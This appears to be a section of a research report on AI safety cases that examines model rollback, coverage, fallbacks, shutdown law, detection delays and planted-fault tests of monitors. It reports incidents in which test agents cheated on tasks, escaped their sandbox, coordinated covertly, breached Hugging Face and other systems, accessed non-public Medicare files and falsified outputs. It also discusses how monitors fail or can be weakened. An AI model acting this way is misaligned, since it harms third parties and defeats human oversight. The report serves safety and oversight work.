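To show what a rollback covers, a developer first needs a list of every stored copy of the weights and every route by which requests reach one. Engineers should then check the list against records kept for other purposes, such as traffic logs, computing bills and the log of who has copied the weights file. If the traffic logs show requests arriving by a route that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. An isolated installation sends no traffic logs back, so the log of file copies may be the only record of it.

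Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose engineers list 40 routes from memory and documents, and traffic logs show 30, of which 27 are on the engineers' list. The engineers found 90 per cent of the logged routes. If they found the same share of all routes, there are about 44 in total. The two lists together contain 43, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if the same routes are hard to find in both sources, such as routes through a forgotten server that keeps no logs.

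The second kind of evidence comes from sending many test requests through every surface after a drill. The Claude routing bug at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests. If a rollback left the same share reaching the old model, a single test request would miss the problem 99.2 per cent of the time. Observers would need 373 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, assuming each request goes to a server at random.

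Observers also need to know which model is answering. API replies usually include the model's name, but other software attaches that label and it could be wrong. A better check is to ask questions, prepared in advance, that the old and new models reliably answer differently. Observers should also look for work that began before the switch, such as large batches of requests that customers submitted to run overnight, or a task that an agent has been working on for hours. If those jobs continue on the old model, the withdrawal isn't complete, even if every new request gets the replacement.

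Contracts are the third kind of evidence. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write deployment corrections into their contracts, so that customers have agreed in advance that they may lose access. A contract with a reseller should also cover:

- the longest time allowed between the developer's notice and the removal of the model
- a contact who answers at any hour
- participation in drills
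- logs showing when the last request was answered
- the same duties for anyone to whom the reseller supplies the model.

The contract should also override any promise to keep the model available, such as the AWS commitment on Fable 5. A contract can require a reseller to act within four hours, but only a drill can show whether it does. A cautious reviewer would leave a reseller out of the coverage figure until it has taken part in a drill, however good its contract is.

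### Why users are the wrong unit

The coverage term in the formula is a share of possible harm. Developers will be tempted to use the share of users instead, because they know how many users each surface has. The two shares could differ if, for example, staff can withdraw a model from everything except copies on customers' own machines.

| Surface | Share of users | Share of possible harm | Does the withdrawal reach it? |
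|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 90% | 10% | Yes |
| API | 9% | 40% | Yes |
| Copies on customers' own machines | 1% | 50% | No |

One per cent of users could plausibly account for half the harm if they can remove the filters and run as many agents as their machines allow, and if nobody outside monitors their requests.

Coverage is 99 per cent when measured by users and 50 per cent when weighted by harm. With the earlier figures for steady harm over 30 days (a four-day response and a withdrawal that works nine times in ten), withdrawal would avert 77 per cent of the harm at 99 per cent coverage and 39 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. If the developer in the first example, whose limit is one in ten million, measured coverage by users, it would calculate a risk of 0.9 in ten million and release the model, although the true risk would be 2.4 in ten million.

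How much each channel counts depends on the hazard, so one model needs several coverage figures. GPT-4o's flattery probably did most of its harm in ChatGPT, where people confide in the model, and a rollback in ChatGPT alone would have covered nearly all of it. For automated cyberattacks, the API and customers' own machines matter far more.

People also move to copies that staff can't reach. If half of the harmful activity on the API shifts this way, the withdrawal prevents only 20 points of harm there instead of 40. Coverage falls to 30 per cent, and the share of harm averted falls to 23 per cent.

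These weights are hard to estimate. A developer can start with its records of past misuse, but those come mostly from the surfaces it monitors, so a surface with no reports may be safe or may just be unmonitored. A better guide is what people can do on each surface, which depends on whether the filters are in place, whether the model can use tools, how many requests one person can send, and whether anyone has checked who that person is. The estimate will be a range, and the developer should use its low end for coverage.

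### What replaces the model

An earlier version of a model may have the same fault, because developers often reuse training data, methods and filters. During the Fable 5 suspension, Notion switched to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic now sends it the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, which is fine if the behaviour is harmless, as Anthropic believes. If the behaviour had been dangerous, replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would have removed very little of the danger.

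Sometimes the fault lies outside the model, as with the Claude bugs and, according to xAI, Grok's antisemitic posts. Restoring an older model but keeping the faulty code might not have fixed either problem. A rollback plan therefore has to cover the instructions, filters and routing as well as the weights, and staff need a record of which changed last.

A developer can test the fallback model before it is needed. Whenever researchers find a new way past the current model's safeguards, they should try it on the fallback too. An older model that was safe enough a year ago may no longer be, since attackers have learned new techniques and developers often build their newest filters for their newest model. If the fallback fails, the developer needs another or a plan to offer no model at all.

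Withdrawal can also hurt people. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt firms' work overnight, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller firms to suffer most because they are likelier to depend on one model. Some customers do work where an interruption could be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues give emergency services and the energy sector as examples, and list four possible fallbacks for such customers:

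- keeping access for an approved list
- an earlier model
- ordinary software
- human operators.

The first of these lowers coverage, because the approved customers still use the faulty model. The last works only if the operators still know how to do the job. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, planning a fallback may be riskier than limiting the AI's role from the start.

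False alarms can make this harm larger than it first appears. Suppose a dangerous fault would occur once in ten years and do 100 units of harm, of which withdrawal would avert 62, a benefit of 6.2 units a year. Suppose also that staff withdraw the model about once a year, usually because of a false alarm, and that each withdrawal does 5 units of harm to people who depend on the model. The net benefit is then only 1.2 units a year. If a tested fallback cuts the harm of each withdrawal to 1 unit, the net benefit rises to 5.2. That gain of 4 units a year is more than faster withdrawal could add, since averting all 100 units of harm would add only 3.8.

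A good fallback also makes managers less reluctant to order a withdrawal, which shortens the decision stage. To test a fallback in advance, a developer can ask its most dependent customers to work with it for a day and report what broke.

### What the law means by withdrawal, recall and shutdown

Laws and bills use similar words for quite different things, and a developer who meets a legal duty may not have shown enough for a safety case.

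| Term | What has to stop | What may continue | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Withdrawal", EU AI Act | Further supply of an AI system | Use by those who already have it | In force |
| "Recall", EU AI Act | Use by organisations that have the system | Private use, on a literal reading | In force |
| "Full shutdown", SB 1047 | Training, and copies a developer controls | Use of copies outside a developer's control | Vetoed in 2024 |
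| Shutdown capability, AI Kill Switch Act | Very large systems that companies offer to others | Systems used only internally | In committee |

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines withdrawal of an AI system as any measure that aims to stop its supply on the EU market, and recall as any measure that aims to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use. Switching off a model for its current users is therefore a recall in EU law, even though nobody returns it. Removing a model from a download page while existing copies keep running is only a withdrawal.

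Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to do. A company that tries to disable every copy and reaches half of them has still carried out a recall, so evidence of a recall doesn't show how many copies it reached. The definition of recall also refers to systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so read literally it leaves out many users of a consumer app.

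The definitions apply to AI systems, but the European Commission's power applies to models. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the EU's official online text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments instead. A company that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101. But Article 93 sets no deadline, and no article defines what recalling a model involves when hundreds of other firms have built systems on it.

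The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able, before they began training, to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy, modified or not, "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists it as defunct.

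The duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer." This made it achievable, since no company could have promised to stop copies that strangers had downloaded, but it left out those copies and stolen ones. The duty also did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, which could have exempted some isolated installations. On a literal reading, the definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which almost no customer spends. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the clause otherwise seems designed to catch small modifications, but a company could have relied on it.

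SB 1047 would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. That could have stopped some copies outside the developer's control, such as stolen weights running on a huge scale, but not a thief renting a few dozen machines. When shutting down a model, the developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

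No American law has yet replaced it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach.

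In November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended that California require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. SB 1047 called only for the capability, not a demonstration of it. Under the panel's proposal, officials could order a shutdown only if there were an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations aren't binding, and the state currently has no power to order a shutdown.

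### The case for releasing weights anyway

Some developers publish their weights knowing that they can never take them back. They have good arguments.

Publishing a model's weights lets far more people look for faults. Outsiders who can only query a model see just its answers, but researchers with the weights can also study its internal activity, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and test it for as long as they like without asking permission. The developer can't cut off a researcher whose findings are embarrassing.

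Defenders can benefit when a model can't be withdrawn. The June 2026 order took Mythos 5 away from security teams that were using it to find and fix weaknesses, while attackers using other models lost nothing. The first of those teams regained access two weeks later, only after the government approved it on 26 June. A team with its own copy of the weights would have kept working, and it could have analysed sensitive code without sending it to another company. Having a copy would also help any hospital or small firm that would suffer from a sudden withdrawal.

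The risk that a release adds may also be small if similar models are already public. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Withholding a model no more capable than Kimi K2.7 would protect very few people. This argument weakens as a model becomes more capable than those already available, and it barely applies to a model that can do something dangerous that no earlier model could.

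A developer who counts on rollback claims that after harm begins, someone will notice and access will end, which will prevent further harm. A developer who publishes weights claims instead that the harm will be small enough, or the benefits large enough, even though access never ends. If the developer in the first example published its model, it couldn't reduce the estimated risk of four in ten million by promising to withdraw it. It could argue that the estimate was too high because defenders would use the model to fix weaknesses before attackers found them. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a measurement of how much faster defenders work with the model.

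When outsiders find a flaw in open-source software and its authors publish a fix, people install it because the flaw puts them at risk. When a model's flaw is that it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, the people who most want that help will keep the old copy. Scrutiny of published weights therefore does more to improve the next model than to make the current one safer.

A rollback can't reach stolen weights, so a developer should lower its coverage figure to allow for the risk of theft. Supporters of open release sometimes argue that this risk makes hosted models irreversible too, but theft may never happen, while publication puts the weights beyond reach for certain.

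A developer can also start by offering the model only through its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model, and publish the weights after six or twelve months if no serious problem appears. The safety case could count rollback as risk reduction during those months. From the day of publication, it would have to show that the model is safe enough without rollback.

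## Evidence on how long problems go unnoticed

Developers withdraw a model only after noticing that something is wrong with it. Staff took two to three days to notice the GPT-4o problem and more than three weeks to notice the Claude routing bug. Drills can't measure this delay, so the evidence has to come from tests with planted faults or from records of real incidents, which became much more detailed in the summer of 2026.

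### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that screen customers' requests, so that the test would show what the models could do without them.

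OpenAI had also tried to isolate the AI agents from the internet and from one another. Many of them had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied their software packages, and went on to break into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

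The times below come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server first leaks confidential data |
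| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
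| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

Sources give different start dates because they date different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when the agents got online. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, as does the press timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face worked from logs on an outside machine the agents used, so its reconstruction includes their preparations. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the breach itself to 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which matches OpenAI's time for the first leak. A safety case should count from 8 July, because from then on the agents could have attacked anyone.

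Hugging Face noticed first, when software that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company did not give an exact time, but it wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the attack earlier that week. The last action it recovered dates from Monday afternoon, so it probably noticed about two days after the first leak. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend signal may have gone unread at first.

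Hugging Face's staff ended the attack by closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. The attack may already have been fading, since Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the coordinators they had identified, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, and that the agents had found little to help them cheat.

OpenAI took much longer. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert two days later concerned agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's research systems, an attack the company describes as separate from the one on Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had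 turned up OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack only when Hugging Face traced that server.

OpenAI therefore took 12 days from the escape to detect the problem, or nine from the first leak. Its response prevented none of the harm to Hugging Face, because the attack had ended a week earlier. Some of the hazard remained after detection. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but it didn't find and shut down one more little-used version from the same family until 29 July.

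### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. On 26 May agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and at about the same time an internal team saw agents using a message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

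The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the message board or understood its significance.

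| If the hazard began with | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| The first internet access through Artifactory | 26 May | 55 |
| Administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 24 |
| Internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | 12 |
| The first leak from Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |

It isn't obvious when detection ended. The on-call staff in June had the authority to recommend stopping the test and knew most of the relevant facts, but they didn't regard the situation as dangerous. A developer could record this as one day of detection followed by a long decision, or as a detection stage that lasted until 20 July. Either is defensible if the record shows the 23 days between the alert and the recognition of danger. A reviewer should ask for both dates, because a developer that reports only the alert would appear to detect problems quickly even when staff misjudged what they saw.

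### The Medicare files and Anthropic's tests

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Detection took between 44 and 74 days, and the government heard about it after 84. The 84-day interval also matters for harm, because a system's owner won't know to change passwords or check files until someone tells it about the access.

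Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had escaped from tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to its report that Claude had breached three companies. The earliest breach dated from April, three to four months before the disclosure. Anthropic took at most that long to notice, and it may have noticed much sooner, because companies investigate before they publish. Disclosure dates are usually the easiest to find, but they give only an upper limit on how long a problem went unnoticed.

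It is unclear whether staff would notice a problem in a public product faster than in a test. A product has filters and millions of users who complain, while a test has engineers who chose to run it. However, The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a system it didn't monitor by default. A developer who cites an incident from a test should explain which of these differences apply.

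### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI argued in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the Hugging Face incident, and it supported this claim with several experiments. If the claim is right, problems in a product could be detected in far less than 12 days.

It first evaluated its production filters, which block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and found that they would have flagged the high-risk answers from ExploitGym. This is weaker evidence than it appears because ExploitGym asks models to write exploits, so a filter that recognises exploits would presumably flag runs that stayed inside the sandbox as well as runs that escaped. Responders could not have used it to identify which agents had escaped. The filter would be more informative in a product, where fewer people have a good reason to ask for exploits.

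OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The attack rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and tools it has in OpenAI's products. This result could justify a lower estimate of how often such attacks start, but it doesn't show how soon anyone would notice one.

The closest match to the claim comes from "auto-review", in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission. In experiments it called preliminary, OpenAI ran auto-review on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, so a safety case would need to establish how many use it.

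The report also claimed that if OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' written reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI gave more precise figures in October. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report, points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

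These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline if the escape means the first internet access on 8 July. The first leak from Hugging Face came 76 hours later, so an alert within half an hour would have given more than three days' warning, and OpenAI would presumably have said so. Thirty hours before the leak was late on 9 July. OpenAI's report describes an agent getting past the network controls that night, after taking control of the machine that hosted its sandbox. If the replay measured from that point, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught agents that had already been online for nearly two days.

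A replay after the event has other limits too:

- The people who improved the monitors knew what had happened. OpenAI said that hindsight had helped it recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor developed this way ought to catch a recording of the same incident, and a fair test would use incidents that its designers had never seen.
- Recorded agents can't react. Real agents that ran into a new obstacle might have given up, or they might have tried something that the monitors would miss.
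- The replay stops at the alert. On 27 June responders received an alert, diagnosed it correctly and let the test continue.
- A replay of one incident doesn't reveal how many false alarms the same settings would produce on an ordinary day.

The recordings may also be imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they found were small and obvious trials, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see, but the two statements may refer to different records. The independent review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation, so the company is the only source for when its staff noticed.

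The September escape, which OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance that it would happen. But it is a single case, and it became known because the monitors caught it.

### Problems that never enter the record

Incident records, like the published withdrawals, leave out problems that nobody has noticed, so the average detection time in a developer's records is a lower bound on the true average.

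The average detection time in a developer's records can be far below the true average. Suppose that new problems arise at a steady rate, and that staff notice half of them after 5 days and the other half after 200. The true average is 102.5 days. A developer that began recording new problems 60 days ago has found only the ones noticed after 5 days, so its recorded average is 5 days. The record also looks consistent, because every detection in it took the same time.

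A developer can recover some of the missing cases by searching old logs whenever it discovers a new kind of problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used its latest methods to review millions of past runs. It found that agents had first written a file to Artifactory on 20 April, three months before staff understood what was happening. The Medicare files came to light in August, while OpenAI was carrying out this kind of review. If the review uncovered them, live monitoring had missed them, and the delay of 44 to 74 days depended on when OpenAI happened to start looking back.

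A second method is to check a random sample of the activity that monitors have passed as safe. Diario TI describes how OpenAI does this. Small classifiers scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and anything they flag goes to a reviewer model that reads the recent conversation. OpenAI isn't sure that the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag. If the reviewer finds three real problems in that sample, the classifiers have probably missed about 60 in total. This estimate leaves out anything that the reviewer would also miss.

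### Planted-fault tests

In a planted-fault test, someone deliberately introduces a problem and records how long it takes others to notice. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. These tests improve on incident records because the developer knows exactly when each fault began and how many there were, including those nobody found.

The person who plants the fault should not be on the response team or the team that built the monitors. Someone who built the monitors would tend to plant faults the monitors were designed to catch. As few people as possible should know about the test, perhaps only the planter and one executive who can end it. Responders must not know that it is under way, or even which month it will happen in, because they would read alerts more carefully and look for the kind of fault they expected. The planter should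 write down the start time and an end date before beginning, and give both to someone outside the company.

A fault has to be realistic enough to test the monitors without endangering anyone.

| Planted fault | What it tests | How it stays harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model that answers requests it should refuse | Whether anyone notices a broken safeguard | Only accounts that the planter controls can reach it |
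| Invented customers who ask for restricted advice in small pieces over several weeks | Whether anyone notices slow, patient misuse | The "restricted" advice is invented material |
| An agent with instructions to contact a forbidden server | Whether anyone notices an escape | The planter owns the server |

The second kind deserves particular attention because a monitor that judges one request at a time may miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with a model designed for long tasks. Staff using the model internally saw failures that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access.

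Planted faults will probably overstate the detection time for problems that users would report. Users posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery within days, but they can't report a planted fault that only fake accounts can see. Planted faults give a fairer estimate for misuse, since people who are getting help with a crime don't complain about it.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it tests containment by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The exercise would also measure how long problems go unnoticed if OpenAI recorded when each attempt succeeded and when a staff member who didn't know about it first noticed the problem.

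### Faults that nobody finds

Suppose the planter introduces ten faults and leaves each in place for 30 days. Staff find seven of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 11 days, and never find the other three.

The seven known times average 4 days, which is too low for the whole set because it leaves out the three longest. Statisticians call those three observations censored, meaning that the developer knows only that each would have taken more than 30 days. Counting them as 30 days each raises the average to 11.8 days, which is still too low. The median is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how long those three would have taken. The fifth and sixth of the ten times are 4 and 6 days, so the median is 5 days. But the median doesn't reflect how long the slowest detections take, and these usually allow the most harm.

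The formula for harm averted handles the missing values better than the average, because it caps the response time at the point when the harm would have ended anyway. If the real hazard would do steady harm for 30 days, a fault that staff haven't found by day 30 has allowed all of the harm, no matter when they would have found it. The share of harm that occurs before detection is then 11.8/30, or 39 per cent. Leaving out the three missed faults would give 13 per cent.

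If the harm would instead last 90 days, the 30-day tests give only a range for the share of harm that occurs before detection. The three missed faults might have been detected on day 31 or never, so the share lies between 13 and 33 per cent. A cautious developer would use the higher figure. A better test leaves each fault in place for as long as the harm it represents would last, although this makes slow hazards expensive to test.

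Sometimes the planter has to remove faults at different times, for example because a new model replaces the one under test. The developer can then use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers apply when patients leave a trial early. At each discovery, it calculates the share of the remaining faults that were just found, then combines these shares into a curve showing what proportion of faults is still unnoticed over time. The method assumes that removals are unrelated to how hard the faults are to find. If the planter removes a fault because a responder is getting suspicious, the results will be wrong.

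Ten faults is also a small sample. By the same reasoning as for drills, three misses in ten are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 61 per cent.

### False alarms

A monitor that flagged everything would find every planted fault immediately. A test of detection time therefore means little without a count of false alarms over the same period, with the monitor at the settings the developer normally uses.

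Suppose a group of criminals holds ten conversations a day with a model, and staff can read 100 of the monitor's alerts a day. On a strict setting, the monitor flags each criminal conversation with a probability of 5 per cent and raises 100 false alarms a day. Staff read every alert, so each criminal conversation has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a person. On a sensitive setting, the monitor flags each one with a probability of 50 per cent but raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Staff read only a tenth of the alerts, so the chance is again 5 per cent (50 per cent × 10 per cent). On either setting, the chance that someone sees at least one of the conversations on a given day is about 40 per cent, and the average wait until that happens is about two and a half days. The sensitive setting shortens the wait only if staff have time to read more alerts.

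OpenAI tries to avoid this trade-off by letting software read most of the alerts. Its first layer accepts many false alarms, and later layers investigate more thoroughly before anyone wakes a member of staff. This monitoring needs extra computing, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) put at an estimated 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run. More automation also makes more of the delay depend on software whose mistakes nobody sees.

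OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under such a rule, the on-call staff in June would have been expected to stop the test, because they could not have shown that the alert was false. A developer would need a good fallback model before adopting the rule for a public product.

### Published detection times

Developers and researchers often report what share of bad conversations a monitor flags. A safety case that relies on withdrawal also needs evidence of how long the monitor takes to flag them. These are the 2026 incident figures that include a time.

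| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of the July attack | Agents escape the sandbox | The security team gets an alert | About 30 minutes | Reconstruction by the developer |
| OpenAI's September escape | A model reaches the internet | A person begins reading the alert | Up to 18 minutes | One real case |
| OpenAI's goal for alerts | The monitor surfaces the activity | Staff get a notification | 30 minutes | Target |
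| OpenAI's pause rule | Staff on call get a serious alert | They pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false | 30 minutes | Rule |
| Hugging Face's new alerts | A serious signal appears | A responder gets a page | Minutes | Target |

None of these comes from a test with deliberately planted faults. The targets, the pause rule and developers' published commitments to withdraw a model all start timing too late, after software has detected something.

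### OpenAI's September proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes what the company thinks a developer should do during reinforcement learning, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends urgent alerts that can pause a run and a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning one that catches a large share of misaligned actions.

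To check a claim of high recall, a reviewer needs to know how many misaligned actions there were to catch. That number is unknown in ordinary operation but known in tests with planted faults. A developer following the proposal would therefore have good reason to run such tests, and could record detection times during them with almost no extra work.

OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in accounts that allow data to be written only once. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions, so they had to estimate them. Unalterable records with a time for every action would let a reviewer establish when a problem began and when it was noticed, without relying on anyone's memory.

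Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI recommends that the software that scores a model during training not have access to this reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to write whatever earns a good score, which would make the monitors much less useful. OpenAI also wants developers to track how well a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level of recognition that would block further progress. More generally, a sufficiently capable model may weaken the monitoring on which detection depends.

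The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of where they were. The proposal doesn't cover detection in a public product, where most of the people talking to the model are strangers, the developer may limit its engineers' access to conversations, as Anthropic did during the Claude routing bug, and a cloud reseller may hold the logs. A developer who measures detection during training therefore can't assume that the same monitors will be as quick after release, and would have to test them by planting faults on each surface that the safety case covers.

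## Hazards for which rollback should earn no credit

A developer that plants faults on every surface and times the response can replace guesses about rollback with measurements. For some hazards no measurement would help, because withdrawing the model would leave the harm untouched. A safety case should give rollback no credit against a hazard if any of these is true:

- The harm is complete before the fastest response the developer has demonstrated.
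- Whatever causes the harm has already left the developer's control.
- The first sign of the problem would be the harm that the safety case is meant to prevent, or there would be no sign at all.
- The hazard can disable detection or withdrawal.

These hazards should earn no credit rather than a small one, because the numbers put into the formula for harm averted would be guesses, and a guess of 20 per cent looks the same on paper as a measurement. With the credit set to zero, the developer has to meet its risk limit by other means. This fits the usual order of work in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and reduce its risk only if they can't.

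### Harm that is over too quickly

In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues use the case to show how badly a human response can lag behind an automated failure.

An autonomous cyberattack could be nearly as fast. Suppose an agent running on a public AI service breaks into a company and copies its customer records in six hours. Among the published cases, the fastest complete response to a misbehaving public model was xAI's, which took about 16 hours to disable the Grok bot. A developer with that response time would get no credit for rollback, because the attack would have ended about ten hours earlier. OpenAI fixed its routing rule in 13 minutes, but it was responding to an outage, which sets off alarms that a quiet intrusion may not.

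The test uses the developer's fastest response because if that is too slow, its ordinary responses will be too. A developer that passes still has to calculate its credit from the full range of its response times. Only demonstrated times count, so a 30-minute target is irrelevant until staff have met it.

Staff can be too slow even when everything works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from older industries to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. One danger it identifies is that an order to stop an agent arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. The person in charge may have made the right decision but had to wait for a procedure to finish, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

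*SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, proposes judging AI systems there partly by the time from detection to containment, because AI shortens attackers' timelines and attacks can spread at machine speed. A developer should also count the time before detection, which in the Hugging Face attack was longer than the attack itself.

An automatic response could change this conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges and to nuclear reactors that shut themselves down. If software reliably stopped the agent ten minutes into a steady six-hour theft, it would prevent about 97 per cent of the harm. To claim that, the developer would need to test the software on many planted attacks of kinds its designers had not seen, and count how often it stopped innocent customers.

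### Harm that no longer needs the model

Withdrawing a model does not remove the answers people already have. If someone spends three weeks collecting help with a biological or chemical weapon and the developer withdraws the model in week four, that person can still carry out an attack in week 20 because they no longer need the model.

O'Brien and colleagues make the same distinction. Disabling an account may contain the incident if the developer catches someone who is still using a model to design a pathogen, but containment has failed if that person has already circulated the design widely. The police might still prevent an attack, but then the developer should claim credit for reporting the person, with evidence of how often police act on such reports in time.

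Rollback should also earn no credit for stolen or published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. The developer needs safeguards that remain when the weights are copied, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these safeguards are also unreliable. People can restore the missing knowledge by supplying it in a prompt or training the model further.

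*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It breaks the expected harm from an AI agent into the chance of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and how widely it affects people. It then compares catching harmful actions, undoing their effects and preventing them by removing the agent's means of doing harm, and concludes that catching and undoing cannot substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows almost directly from the meaning of "irreversible", so the hard part in practice is deciding which harms are irreversible.

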